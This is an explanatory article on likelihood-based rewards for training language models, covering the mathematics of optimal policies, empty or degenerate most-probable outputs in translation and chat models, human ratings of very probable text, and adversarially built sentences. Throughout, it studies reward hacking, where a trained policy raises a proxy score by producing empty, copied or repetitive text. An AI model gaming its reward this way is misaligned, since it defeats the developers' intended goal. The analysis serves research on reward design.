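# Rewards defined as likelihood under a generative model, and how they are exploited

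## What it means to use a probability as a reward

A generative model assigns a probability to every possible output of some kind, such as sentences, images, or sequences of sensor readings. Language models, a familiar example, are trained on large collections of human writing, and a well-trained one gives ordinary prose a far higher probability than a string of random characters. If the model has learned which texts people write, developers could train a second system by rewarding it for writing texts that are probable under the model. Every output would get a score without anyone having to grade it, and gibberish should score badly.

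Such a score is a likelihood reward. Its effects depend on how the probability is converted into a reward, which model supplies it, and what else the training objective contains. A hundred flips of a biased coin can show most of this.

### From tokens to a score

A language model builds up the probability of a text piece by piece. The pieces are tokens (words or fragments of words), and at each position the model gives a probability for every token that could come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate the task with a sentence about the water of Walden Pond that breaks off after "so beautifully": "blue" or "clear" would be likely, "refrigerator" would not. The chain rule of probability then gives the whole text y, with T tokens, the product of these conditional probabilities:

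p(y) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × … × p(y_T | y₁, …, y_T−1)

The product of many probabilities below 1 quickly becomes tiny, so it is easier to work with its logarithm, the log-likelihood, which is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a text that scores one nat lower is about 2.7 times less probable. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens, T, gives the mean log-probability per token. Perplexity is e raised to minus that mean, so a perplexity of 20 corresponds to choosing among 20 equally probable tokens at every step.

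The product of the token probabilities, the sum of their logarithms and the mean of their logarithms can all serve as rewards. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) lists published methods that use the raw product and others that use the mean log-probability. The product and the sum always rank outputs in the same order, but they give very different training signals. A 200-token passage can easily have a probability near 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and the difference between two such probabilities is practically zero, while their logarithms may differ by tens of nats.

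Using the mean of the token log-probabilities instead of the sum can reverse the ranking of answers with different lengths. For example, suppose a two-token answer has probability 0.5 for each token, and a twenty-token answer has probability 0.8 for each token. The short answer scores higher on the sum (−1.4 nats against −4.5), but the long one scores higher on the mean (−0.22 against −0.69). Each rule therefore has a length bias that training can exploit.

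### The most probable sequence and the typical one

*On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (Meister, Wiher and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. If 100 flips are treated as a text of 100 tokens, and p is the coin's true distribution, each heads adds −0.51 nats to the log-likelihood and each tails adds −0.92. All heads therefore scores −51.1 nats, and any particular sequence with 60 heads scores −67.3. All heads is the mode, meaning the single most probable output, and the gap of 16.2 nats makes it about 11 million times as probable as any one sequence with 60 heads.

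It is also an output that almost certainly nobody will ever see, because its probability is about 6.5 × 10⁻²³, or one run in 15 billion trillion. Each sequence with exactly 60 heads is far less likely, but there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ of them, and together they make up 8% of all runs. About 97% of runs have between 50 and 70 heads, with log-likelihoods between −71.4 and −63.2.

The average negative log-likelihood of a distribution's own samples is its entropy, here 67.3 nats. An output is typical if its log-likelihood is close to that average. In the formal theorem that Meister and colleagues give, typical sequences together come to hold nearly all of the probability as sequences grow longer. They add that the theorem applies only to processes with stable long-run statistics, which neural language models are not guaranteed to have. The idea is therefore only a useful analogy for text, but a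 score far above the average for a model's own samples is still as unusual as one far below it.

### Which model supplies the probability

The policy is the system being trained, a distribution over outputs. Likelihood rewards can be set up in at least four ways, which differ in what the policy can exploit.

1. A frozen model scores what the policy writes. A student that learns from a teacher model's probabilities belongs here.
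2. The policy scores its own outputs. The reward is then its own confidence, and the scorer changes with every update.
3. A model scores a fixed target that the policy does not write, such as the known answer to a mathematics problem. The policy writes only what comes before the target, and can raise the score only through that context.
4. The policy supplies the model. It might write a program that assigns a probability to some data, and receive the reported probability as its reward. Unless something checks the program, the reported number need not be a probability at all.

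The mathematics is cleanest for a frozen scorer.

### What the best policy looks like

If p is the frozen model and q is the policy, the simplest objective is the expected score, E_q[log p(y)], averaged over the policy's own outputs. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so the best policy puts all its probability on the mode, p's most likely output. For the coin, that means all heads every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the same collapse follows from any reward with a single best output, including a perfect one. Maximising an expected score gives no credit for variety, so a loss of variety is not in itself evidence of a bad reward.

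One remedy is to pay for variety directly, by adding the policy's entropy H(q) with some weight b. Finding the optimum takes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

KL(q || p) = E_q[log q(y) − log p(y)]

It is never negative, and it is zero only when q and p are identical. Since H(q) is −E_q[log q], the objective rearranges as follows:

E_q[log p] + b H(q) = −b E_q[log q − (1/b) log p]

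The term (1/b) log p is the logarithm of p^(1/b). Dividing p^(1/b) by its sum over all outputs, Z, gives a probability distribution and changes the objective only by a constant, b log Z. The rest of the objective is −b times the KL divergence of q from this distribution. KL divergence is smallest when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is proportional to p^(1/b). In *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, Dymetman (2026) uses the same fact to derive the general rule that, for any reward r and an entropy bonus of weight b, the best policy is proportional to e^(r/b).

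At b = 1, the exponent and Z are both 1, and the objective is exactly −KL(q || p). Maximising log-likelihood plus entropy at equal weight is therefore the same as minimising the reverse KL from the policy to the model. This is the only weight at which the optimal policy is p. A smaller b sharpens the distribution, moving probability towards outputs that were already more probable, and a larger b flattens it.

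In the coin example, a policy that always writes all heads gains 16.2 nats of log-likelihood over honest sampling from p but loses 67.3 nats of entropy. At b = 1, it therefore scores worse than honest sampling. It scores better once b drops below about 0.24, although the best policy still lies somewhere between the two.

Reverse KL averages over the policy's samples, whereas ordinary training of a generative model minimises forward KL, KL(p || q), which averages over the target's samples. Forward KL penalises q for missing anything the target produces. Reverse KL penalises q for producing what is rare under the target, but penalises omissions only lightly. Suppose a policy writes only sequences with exactly 60 heads, all equally often, and so omits 92% of what the coin produces. Its forward KL is infinite, but its reverse KL is only 2.5 nats. Both directions have the same minimum if the policy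 can reach it, but in practice no policy does, so the choice of direction matters.

The more common recipe in language-model training replaces the entropy bonus with a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. Let the reference be p itself, as when a model's original probabilities reward its own further training:

E_q[log p] − b KL(q || p) = (1 + b) E_q[log p] + b H(q)

This has the same form as before, with the likelihood term multiplied by 1 + b, so the optimum is proportional to p^(1 + 1/b). *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) proves this and identifies the result with the "power distribution" that some researchers already sample from to improve a model's reasoning without training it. The exponent is above 1 for every b, so a stronger penalty brings the policy closer to p but never makes them equal.

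| Weight b | Share of heads with entropy bonus | Share of heads with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.0% | 61.0% |
| 1 | 60.0% | 69.2% |
| 0.5 | 69.2% | 77.1% |
| 0.1 | 98.3% | 98.9% |

With the KL penalty at b = 0.1, the exponent is 11, and the probability of heads rises from 60% to 98.9% per flip. About 32% of samples are then runs of 100 heads, despite the penalty.

The problem is that this objective counts p twice, as both the reward and the reference. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) uses a Lagrange multiplier to derive the general rule: the optimum is the reference multiplied by e^(r/b). If the reference is a different model, p enters only through the reward, and the best outputs have to be reasonably probable under both models. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) derives the reward that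 would produce a desired distribution. That reward is positive where the reference gives an output too little probability and negative where it gives too much. If the reference is already the desired distribution, the right reward is zero everywhere.

The problem is worse when the policy scores itself, because the reward term becomes E_q[log q], which is minus the entropy, and the objective then rewards losing variety. With a KL penalty of weight b towards the starting model p, the optimum is proportional to p^(b/(b − 1)) when b is above 1. When b is 1 or less, the optimal policy produces only the mode of p. At b = 0.1, the coin lands heads 98.9% of the time with a frozen scorer and 100% of the time when the policy scores itself.

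### Sharpening a sequence is not sharpening its tokens

The coin's flips are independent, so raising the probability of the whole sequence to a power has the same effect as raising the probability of each flip to that power. This equivalence fails in language because the choice of one token changes what can follow.

Suppose two first words are equally probable, but the first has only one possible continuation and the second has a thousand equally probable ones. Sharpening each next-token distribution, by squaring its probabilities and rescaling, leaves the two words tied. Sharpening the distribution over complete sequences in the same way makes the first word a thousand times as probable as the second, because the second word's probability is divided among a thousand sequences and squaring shrinks smaller probabilities by a larger factor. Tomihari and Sato prove the general result that sequence-level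 sharpening, compared with token-by-token sharpening, favours tokens after which the rest of the text is more predictable.

Training a policy on whole-sequence log-likelihood encourages it to steer early towards contexts with few plausible continuations, even if the token that leads there is no more probable than the alternatives.

### What would count as exploiting it

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing what the designers wanted the reward to encourage. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives one formal definition. It compares a proxy reward (the one in use) with the true reward (the one the designers care about), and calls the pair hackable if the two rewards rank any two policies in opposite order. If every randomised policy is allowed, a pair is unhackable only when the two rewards rank all policies identically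 or one of them is constant. Almost any likelihood reward is hackable in this sense, so the definition does little to separate dangerous rewards from harmless ones.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, also require the proxy to correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, since otherwise it was never a sensible proxy. Hacking occurs if optimising the proxy then yields a lower true reward than the base policy had. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe much the same thing as probability shifting towards outputs that score high on the proxy but worse on the true objective.

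The test by Laidlaw and colleagues fits likelihood rewards well because ordinary sampling from p is an obvious base policy. An exploit is then an output that scores higher than typical samples, is worse than they are by some standard other than the score, and can be found by the optimiser in use.

Tomihari and Sato show that, as the exponent rises, average quality changes at a rate equal to the covariance between quality and log-likelihood among the sharpened policy's own samples. Slightly more sharpening therefore helps if the more probable samples tend to be better. When they used an exponent of 4 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics, accuracy on 500 competition problems rose from 50.8% with ordinary sampling to 71.4%. The same procedure on a randomly initialised network raised the mean log-likelihood from −13.4 to −12.4 nats per token, but accuracy stayed at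 zero. Under the correlation test, this second case is not hacking, because likelihood was unrelated to correctness from the start. The covariance can also change from positive to negative as sharpening increases, so early gains are weak evidence that further sharpening will help.

A generative model can give bad outputs very high probability because training barely penalises the error. Probabilities sum to 1, so whatever a model gives to strings that nobody writes, it takes from strings that people do write, and this raises its training loss, but only very slightly. If a model of the coin is right except that it puts an extra one-millionth of its probability on all tails, its average training loss rises by about a millionth of a nat, which adds up to only one nat over a million training sequences. Yet all tails now scores −13.8 nats, which is 37 nats above all heads and more than 53 above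 a typical sequence. Normal passages of text have log-likelihoods hundreds of nats below zero, which leaves far more room for this kind of error. In machine translation, the most probable output is often the empty string.

Whether a system ends up at such an output depends on how it searches. Skalse and colleagues define optimising as running a search that tends towards higher reward but may not find the maximum. In the faulty coin model, a greedy search takes the more probable face at each flip, so it produces all heads and never reaches all tails. Drawing five million samples and keeping the highest-scoring one will almost certainly turn up all tails, while the best of the other samples will have only 83 or 84 heads. Reinforcement learning resembles both searches. It can move gradually towards all heads, because each additional head raises the reward. It can find the all-tails error only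 by sampling it, which is more likely in a long training run because so many samples are drawn.

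## The most probable output of a language model

Ordinary text generation reveals little about a language model's mode, its most probable output. Translation systems have long used beam search, which writes from left to right and keeps only a fixed number of the best partial translations at each step, so it can easily drop the prefix that leads to the mode. Checking every output is impossible. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) point out that a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more translations of up to 20 tokens than there are atoms in the observable universe. They nevertheless found a way to identify the mode with certainty.

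### How exact search works

The log-likelihood of a text is a sum of negative numbers, so a prefix can only lose score as it grows. Once a prefix scores below some complete output, nothing that begins with it can be the mode. The search uses this as follows:

1. Run beam search and take the score of the translation it finds as the bound.
2. Build up outputs one token at a time, following each branch to its end before starting the next (a depth-first search), and at every step try the end-of-sentence token first.
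3. Abandon any prefix that scores below the bound.
4. Raise the bound whenever a complete output beats it.

When no prefixes are left, the best complete output is the mode.

This search can finish because different prefixes of the same length exclude one another, so their probabilities add up to at most 1. If the bound corresponds to a probability p, at most 1/p prefixes of any given length can survive. A complete output with a log-probability of −9.4 nats therefore limits the search to about 12,000 prefixes per length. Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022), in *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, counted the network runs needed for each translation. About half of their translations needed no more than 1,000 runs, some needed around 100,000, and none reached a million.

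Other models may not be this easy. Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, prove that finding the mode is NP-hard, so a fast method for all models would also solve many problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Their proof uses a model that writes m random bits, then stops if the bits satisfy a logical formula and adds one more random symbol if they don't. The mode has probability 2^−m, so the bound eliminates none of the 2^m bit strings. Exact search is fast only when some complete output is fairly probable, and in real models that output is often the empty string.

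### What the searches found

Stahlberg and Byrne used exact search to find the mode, or most probable translation, of each of 2,169 news sentences in an English–German translation model. The model was a Transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. For 51.8% of the sentences, the mode was the empty translation, an end-of-sentence token with nothing before it. BLEU, which scores word overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100, was 30.3 with beam search and 2.1 with exact search. Beam search, which kept ten partial translations at a time, missed the mode for 57.7% of the sentences, and the system was usable only because of these misses. A larger and more carefully tuned Transformer still had an empty mode for 25.8% of the sentences.

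*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) applied the same search to five other models. Three have 7 billion parameters: LLaMA-7B, which was trained only to continue text, and Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions of it trained further on instructions or conversations.

| Model | Task | Inputs with an empty mode |
|---|---|---|
| MarianMT | Chinese–English translation | 57.7% |
| GPT-2, 345 million parameters | Writing the last sentence of a short story | 28.7% |
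| LLaMA-7B | Answering instructions | 70.7% |
| Alpaca | Answering instructions | 16% |
| Guanaco | Answering instructions | 7.7% |

Alpaca and Guanaco learned from examples that always included a full response, which probably explains their lower rates of empty modes. Some non-empty modes were also poor. Alpaca's mode was the string "nooutput" in angle brackets for 46 of 1,000 prompts. Guanaco's was often a piece of the prompt, and LLaMA-7B's often repeated the prompt. Most of the prompts that gave LLaMA-7B a non-empty mode were factual questions with a single answer.

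These models date from 2023 or earlier and are far weaker than current ones. There seems to be no published exact search on a newer model. *When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) comes closest, with tests on models of up to 8 billion parameters from the more recent Qwen3 and Olmo3 families. It looked for probable answers by using beam search with at most three beams, by picking the most probable of up to 32 samples, and by sampling from sharpened distributions. The methods that found more probable answers were not reliably more accurate. Among 32 answers to the same prompt, the correlation between probability and correctness averaged about zero, except on competition mathematics, where it was positive.

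This leaves open whether the modes of newer models are empty, because an output with a probability of one in 10,000 has only a 0.3% chance of appearing among 32 samples. Exact search would also be hard to run on models that write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, because the 1/p limit would be extremely large unless some short output were fairly probable.

### How a perfect model can have a bad mode

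Stahlberg and Byrne took the empty translations as evidence of a serious error in the model, but Yoshida and colleagues show that even a model with no error can have a bad mode if its training data contain a little noise.

Suppose an input has N good outputs, all equally probable. With probability e, noise replaces the good output in a training example with one of M bad outputs, also equally probable. A model that learns this distribution perfectly gives each good output a probability of (1 − e)/N and each bad one e/M. The bad outputs are the more probable ones when

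e/M > (1 − e)/N, which is the same as e > M/(N + M).

Suppose there are M = 10 equally likely bad outputs. If a simple sentence has 20 equally good translations, the most probable output is a good one unless more than a third of the training data is noise. For a scientific abstract that could be written in 2^100 equally good ways, that threshold falls to about 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰. If one training example in a trillion is bad, each bad abstract has probability 10⁻¹³ and each good one less than 10⁻³⁰. Sampling from the model would then produce a bad abstract about once in a trillion attempts, but exact search for the most probable output would produce one every time.

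Yoshida and colleagues call these bad outputs low-entropy distractors, because the noise falls on so few outputs that each gets a large share of it. Yoshida's thesis on the same work, *Making the Most of your Model* (2023), compares them to the black frames in a television feed that drops one frame in a thousand and shows a black screen instead. If the next picture could be any of several thousand equally probable ones, each is less probable than a black screen, so the most probable next frame is black.

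Noise that is spread over many outputs can make the mode better than a typical sample. Suppose each word of a 100-word story has an independent one-in-ten chance of a spelling mistake. Samples from a perfect model then contain ten mistakes on average, and only about one in 38,000 has none. The mode has no mistakes, because the correct spelling of each word is the most probable choice.

The formula also explains why the problem is worse for longer and more open-ended tasks. Ten more yes-or-no choices multiply N by 1,024 and divide the tolerable noise rate by about the same factor. In *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020) found that human translations had an average log-probability of about −0.40 nats per token in German–English models, while the empty translation averaged −8.94 nats in total. At those averages, the empty translation is more probable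 once the human one reaches 23 tokens. The empty translation's probability falls as the source sentence gets longer, but Yoshida and colleagues found that it falls much too slowly to stay below the human translation's. In Stahlberg and Byrne's experiment, the empty translation was the most probable output for nearly every sentence of more than 40 tokens.

Tasks with one right answer are a good test of this account. In *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection*, Forster, Meister and Cotterell (2021) ran exact search on models that inflect words in 90 languages, such as giving the genitive plural of the German "Bruder". The empty string was never the most probable output of their Transformer, because its log-probability averaged −6.6 nats while that of the best inflection averaged −0.6. The empty string was still more probable than the empty translation in the German–English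 models. Grammar correction is similar, since a sentence usually has few good corrections. Stahlberg and colleagues found that the most probable correction had 40% of the total probability on average, and that larger beams did not make the output worse.

### Noisy data or model error

Real training data contain such noise. Yoshida reports that 0.39% of the translations in Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings, are empty. If every sentence were equally likely to have an empty translation, a perfect model of Europarl would have an empty most probable output for every sentence whose most probable non-empty translation had a probability below 0.39%.

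But noisy data cannot fully explain the empty translations. Shi and colleagues removed every German–English training pair with an empty side, and beam search with a beam size of 512 still returned empty translations for 52.5% of their 200 German test sentences. They traced this to two features of the training.

The first was label smoothing, a common technique that trains the network to give the correct token a probability of 0.9 instead of 1 and to spread the rest over the vocabulary. It lowered the score of human translations from −0.40 to −0.51 nats per token, a difference that adds up over a long sentence. Without label smoothing, 43% of the translations were empty.

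The second cause was the end-of-sentence token. Every training sentence ends with the same token, so the network learns to give it some probability at every position, including the first, where it never appears in training. Shi and colleagues replaced it with a separate token for each sentence length. The score of the empty translation fell from −9.4 to −30.7 nats, and the share of empty translations fell to 2.5%. The output was still too short, at about 74% of the length of the human translations.

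The GPT-2 story model is also evidence of model error. Its training stories were clean, and Yoshida and colleagues suspect the empty endings are left over from the model's earlier training on other text. Forster and colleagues found that too little training data is another cause. An older type of model trained on only 56 examples of Zarma, a West African language, had an empty mode for 81% of its test words.

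A little probability on one short string is enough to make it the mode, whether that probability comes from the model's errors or from noise in its training data. The remedy depends on the source, because a better model would correct the errors but reproduce the noise more faithfully.

### Whether modes are bad in themselves

Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, argue that nobody should expect the mode to be good. In an English–German news test, 1,000 samples per sentence covered on average only 7% to 9% of the total probability. On held-out training data, samples matched human translations in length and word use better than beam search did. Eikema and Aziz conclude that the mode holds so little probability that it is essentially arbitrary, and they recommend choosing the translation that agrees best with a set of samples. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language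 Models* (2026) repeats part of this view, describing the mode as both out of reach for sampling and undesirable as text.

Empty translations were rare among the samples. Where they appeared at all, they made up about 1.2 in 1,000 samples. This rarity offers little protection in a long reinforcement-learning run. LLaMA-7B gives the empty output an average probability of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, so 100,000 samples would include roughly eleven empty ones. For most prompts, an empty output would get the highest log-likelihood reward available.

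Low probability alone does not seem to explain why modes are bad. If it did, the most probable output of any fixed length should usually be bad too, but Yoshida and colleagues found good ones when they restricted exact search to a single length. For a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand, MarianMT's overall mode was empty and scored −7.91 nats. Its most probable 12-token translation was good, despite a lower score of −9.60: "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people." In a random selection of 30 fixed-length endings from the story model, all were grammatical and relevant.

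The length has to suit the content. When it was too short, the translation often broke off or left something out, and when it was too long, the search sometimes added padding. For example, "Now I'm your family" gained a hash sign at each end when it had to fill 12 tokens.

This result counts strongly against the idea that the most probable text is bad in general. It does not settle whether noise or model error is to blame, because fixing the length removes the empty string whatever its cause. Yoshida and colleagues stopped at 12 tokens because longer outputs have lower probabilities, which weakens the bound and makes the search take too much computation. Texts that short leave little room for the repetition loops seen in longer ones. They ran this test only on the translation and story models, not on the LLaMA family, where copied prompts were also a problem.

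Stahlberg and Byrne offer some evidence for longer sentences. On 48% of their test set, they searched for the most probable translation with the same length as the human one. These translations scored 37.9 BLEU, against 37.0 for ordinary beam search. Setting a minimum length worked less well. When the minimum was a quarter of the source length, many of the most probable translations were still less than half as long as the source.

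They also tried dividing the log-likelihood by the length, which is close to using the mean log-probability per token as a reward. Exact search then produced translations of about the right length, with a BLEU score of 36.4, which is much better than the empty string. But Yoshida and colleagues note that dividing by length would not prevent copying, because a copy of the input is about as long as a real translation.

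For LLaMA-7B, they instead trained a classifier to predict from a partial answer whether the finished answer would be good, and added its log-probability to the beam search score. Human raters preferred the result 55% of the time and ordinary beam search 30.5% of the time. The classifier learned from the scores of a reward model, a network that rates the quality of answers, so the improvement may come as much from those scores as from removing degenerate outputs.

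## How people judge very probable text

Exact search finds the text that a likelihood reward ultimately favors, but a system in training produces a lot of moderately probable text before it reaches a mode. Human ratings show how quality changes as probability rises, at least for text that models ordinarily write. They reveal little about bad text that a model would rarely write but would score highly. Finding such text takes a deliberate search.

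### The likelihood trap

In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020), Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues gave GPT-2 the first 20 words of a news article and had it write the next 30 tokens. They picked 100 continuations across a wide range of log-likelihoods, and 146 crowdworkers rated them on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality". Average ratings rose with log-likelihood up to −58.09 nats, about −1.9 per token, and then fell, a pattern Zhang and colleagues call the likelihood trap.

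One of their prompts was about the Atlanta Falcons' start to the football season. A sensible continuation about one of the players had a log-likelihood of −74 nats. Another continuation finished the sentence and then copied the prompt word for word. It scored −14, making it about 10²⁶ times as probable. Repetition is one reason people gave low ratings to the most probable text. At the other extreme, a jumble of broken names after a different prompt scored −229.

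The falling part of the curve is based on little data, because each point averages only five sentences. Readers also often disagreed, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.196 in a larger study with the same kind of task, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But Meister and colleagues, using log-likelihood per token, found a similar turning point in ratings of stories by another version of GPT-2.

Zhang and colleagues tested a method that rewards likelihood only up to the turning point, and in a comparison with over 38,000 paired ratings it did worse than all the standard ways of favouring probable tokens. Their method draws ordinary samples, discards any with a log-likelihood above −58.09 nats, and keeps the others with a probability that rises with their likelihood. This approximates the best policy for a likelihood reward with an entropy bonus and a ceiling.

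The problem was partly that one likelihood ceiling did not suit every prompt. Only 0.5% of samples scored above it for one prompt, but nearly half did for others, and discarding those samples left the worse ones. Total likelihood also doesn't measure everything readers care about. Zhang and colleagues paired ordinary samples with samples of equal log-likelihood from a moderately sharpened next-token distribution, and raters clearly preferred the sharpened samples.

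### The expected-information account

Meister and colleagues suggest that the turning point arises because readers find text hard to follow when it carries too much information and dull when it carries too little. The negative log-likelihood of a text measures this information, which is the part a reader could not have predicted. They therefore propose that human-like text is typical, as in the coin example, meaning that it carries about as much information as the entropy of a good model.

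Meister and colleagues tested this on stories by GPT-2 and news summaries by BART, another Transformer. For each prompt or article, they estimated the model's entropy from 100 samples and took the range within one standard deviation of it. Five people rated each text, whether it was written by a human or generated by one of several methods, from beam search to ordinary sampling. Texts inside the range had significantly higher average ratings than texts outside it. The human text and the three best-rated machine texts for each input also fell inside the range more often than ordinary samples did. The worst-rated texts tended to be far too probable, even after adjusting for length.

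This supports only half of the account. Fewer than 5% of the rated texts were less probable than the expected range, so the study barely tested whether too much information makes text worse. The evidence that too little information makes text worse is confounded. Very probable texts came mostly from methods that favour probable tokens, and those methods tend to produce loops and stock phrases, so raters may have marked the texts down for these faults rather than for low information itself. The results of fixed-length exact search also suggest this, because its outputs were mostly good even though no other output of the same length carried less information.

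Text can contain the expected amount of information and still be bad, and Meister and colleagues do not claim otherwise. Suppose a 30-token continuation copies 25 tokens from the prompt at −0.5 nats each, then adds five random tokens at −12 each. Its total log-probability is −72.5 nats, close to the −74 of the sensible continuation about the Falcons. A reward for being close to the entropy would remove the incentive to write the mode, but it would score this text about as highly as a good one.

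### Newer models and preference training

Most current chatbots have gone through preference training. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training raises the reward model's score r while penalising drift from the original model p. With a penalty of weight b, the earlier rule for the best policy q becomes, in logarithms:

log q(y) = log p(y) + r(y)/b − log Z

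*A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (Tan, Valvoda and colleagues, 2024) uses this to derive a trade-off between likelihood and reward. Over a large collection of samples from q, the average of log q(y) is close to minus the entropy of q, which is fixed. The averages of log p(y) and r(y)/b therefore have a roughly constant sum, so a collection with a higher average log-likelihood under the original model has a lower average reward.

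An experiment on a preference-trained version of Llama 2 7B used five sampling methods at five temperatures (a higher temperature flattens the next-token distribution). Among the 50,000 individual answers, log-likelihood under the original model had a rank correlation of +0.38 with the reward. Among large collections of answers, average log-likelihood and average reward had a correlation of −0.93, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox.

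The second number makes the theorem look stronger than it is. In a large collection drawn by ordinary sampling, both averages also settle near their means, so only small chance differences are left to trade off. The wide spread in the experiment came from changing the sampling settings, since higher temperatures gave less probable answers and higher rewards. "Quality" here also means the score of the reward model used in training, and no people rated the answers. Still, the experiment is a warning about likelihood rewards, because shifting the whole output towards more probable text did not raise the average score, even though probability and score were positively correlated among individual answers.

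*Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion for reasoning problems. It describes tests with 100 answers from Qwen-2.5-3B to each of 1,500 problems, using a log-probability threshold to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Raising the threshold to −2.5 made the sorting more accurate, raising it further to −1.0 made little difference, and anything higher made it less accurate. Accuracy fell because many correct answers were below the threshold, so the decline does not show that the most probable answers were wrong. In these tests, low probability was a useful sign that an answer might be wrong, but an answer did not have to be very probable to be correct.

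Two studies confirm that people do not write the most probable text. Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *The Truncation Blind Spot*, measured where human word choices rank in the predictions of five open models. About half of the tokens in human text were not the model's top prediction, and 18% were outside its top ten. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Likelihood Trap*, found that standard sampling methods with Qwen3-8B picked the top two candidates far more often than people do. They also report that open models of this size still fall into loops and bland wording. Neither comparison of ranks measures quality, since an unusual word can be apt or wrong.

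Garcés Arias and colleagues include human quality ratings of 300 texts on a scale from 1 to 5. Human-written text averaged 3.26 and text from beam search averaged 2.00. The paper also reports a correlation of only 0.097 between quality and "estimated machine probability". That probability is a detector's estimate that a machine wrote the text, and it has little to do with how probable the text is under a language model. The detector gave high estimates to both a repetitive passage and an incoherent one, so the weak correlation is not evidence for or against the likelihood trap.

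### Sentences built to fool a model

All these studies used text produced by people or standard generation methods. A system trained on a likelihood reward may produce text unlike this, and bad text that is too rare to appear among 100 rated sentences could still score highly. Golan, Siegelman and colleagues searched for such text in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022).

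The difficulty is that a computer cannot easily check whether a sentence sounds wrong to people. Golan and colleagues used a second language model as a stand-in. If two models disagree sharply about which of two sentences is more probable, at least one of them must be wrong, and people can then settle which. The procedure alters a sentence so that a target model still gives it a high probability while an opposing model does not:

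1. Start with a natural eight-word sentence from Reddit.
2. Choose one of the eight positions and search a vocabulary of 29,157 words for the replacement that most reduces the sentence's probability under the opposing model. Rule out any replacement that would make the sentence less probable than the original under the target model.
3. Move on to another position, and stop when eight attempts in a row bring no improvement.

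The two models then swap roles, and the procedure repeats from the same sentence. For example, Golan and colleagues began with "Luke has a ton of experience with winning". With ELECTRA as the target and GPT-2 as the opponent, the result was "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys". With the roles reversed, it was "Diddy has a wealth of experience with grappling".

They applied this procedure to every pair of nine models. Two were tables of how often two-word and three-word sequences occur, and two were recurrent networks (an RNN and an LSTM), an older design that processes text one word at a time. The other five were Transformers: GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa, XLM and ELECTRA. For each pair, they ran the procedure on 100 starting sentences and kept the ten sets on which the two models disagreed most, while making sure that the starting sentences ranged from improbable to very probable. One hundred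 native English speakers, in groups of ten, then chose which of two sentences they would be more likely to come across in the world.

These are three of the pairs on which a model failed worst. Both sentences in each pair are altered versions of the same original, and all ten people chose the first.

| Sentence pair | Log-likelihood under the model that failed | Log-likelihood under the other model |
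|---|---|---|
| "You can reach his stories on an instant." | −64.92 (GPT-2) | −59.98 (RoBERTa) |
| "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope." | −40.45 (GPT-2) | −90.87 (RoBERTa) |
| "However they will still compare you to others." | −53.40 (RoBERTa) | −31.59 (GPT-2) |
| "Why people who only give themselves to others." | −48.66 (RoBERTa) | −47.13 (GPT-2) |
| "That is the narrative we have been sold." | −56.14 (BERT) | −26.31 (GPT-2) |
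| "This is the week you have been dying." | −50.66 (BERT) | −39.50 (GPT-2) |

GPT-2 assigns the sentence about the antelope roughly 42 billion times the probability of the sentence it was paired with. Across all such pairs, GPT-2's probabilities still matched people's judgments best, while those of the RNN and the two frequency tables matched them far less often than random guessing would.

The comparison between an altered sentence and its natural original matters more for likelihood rewards. The target model always gave the altered sentence at least as high a probability as the original, so if its probabilities matched human judgement, people should have chosen the altered sentence at least half the time. Instead, people systematically preferred the original for all nine target models, including GPT-2, even when a strong target model was paired with a much weaker opponent.

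### What the search adds to the ratings

The search is an adversarial test because it uses the model's own scores to find the model's mistakes. The vocabulary allows about 5 × 10³⁵ eight-word sequences, almost none of which would ever appear in a sample. A ratings study measures how well likelihood tracks quality on average across a chosen set of texts. An optimiser can search outside that set, and it needs only one high-scoring region of bad text to exploit.

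In a control using randomly chosen pairs of natural sentences, Golan and colleagues found no significant difference between the nine models in how well they predicted people's choices. Even the table of two-word frequencies did well, and its faults became obvious only with pairs on which the models disagreed. Good agreement with people's choices on ordinary text is therefore weak evidence that a likelihood reward will hold up under optimisation.

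However, the search only kept the target model's score at or above that of the original sentence while lowering the other model's score. It did not maximise likelihood. The altered sentences are therefore bad text with a probability that is ordinary for a natural sentence, and sometimes high, but they need not score far above all good text. A policy would have little incentive to produce them unless higher-scoring text were unavailable. They do show that bad text can have a normal likelihood, which is a different failure from an empty translation scoring higher than every real one.

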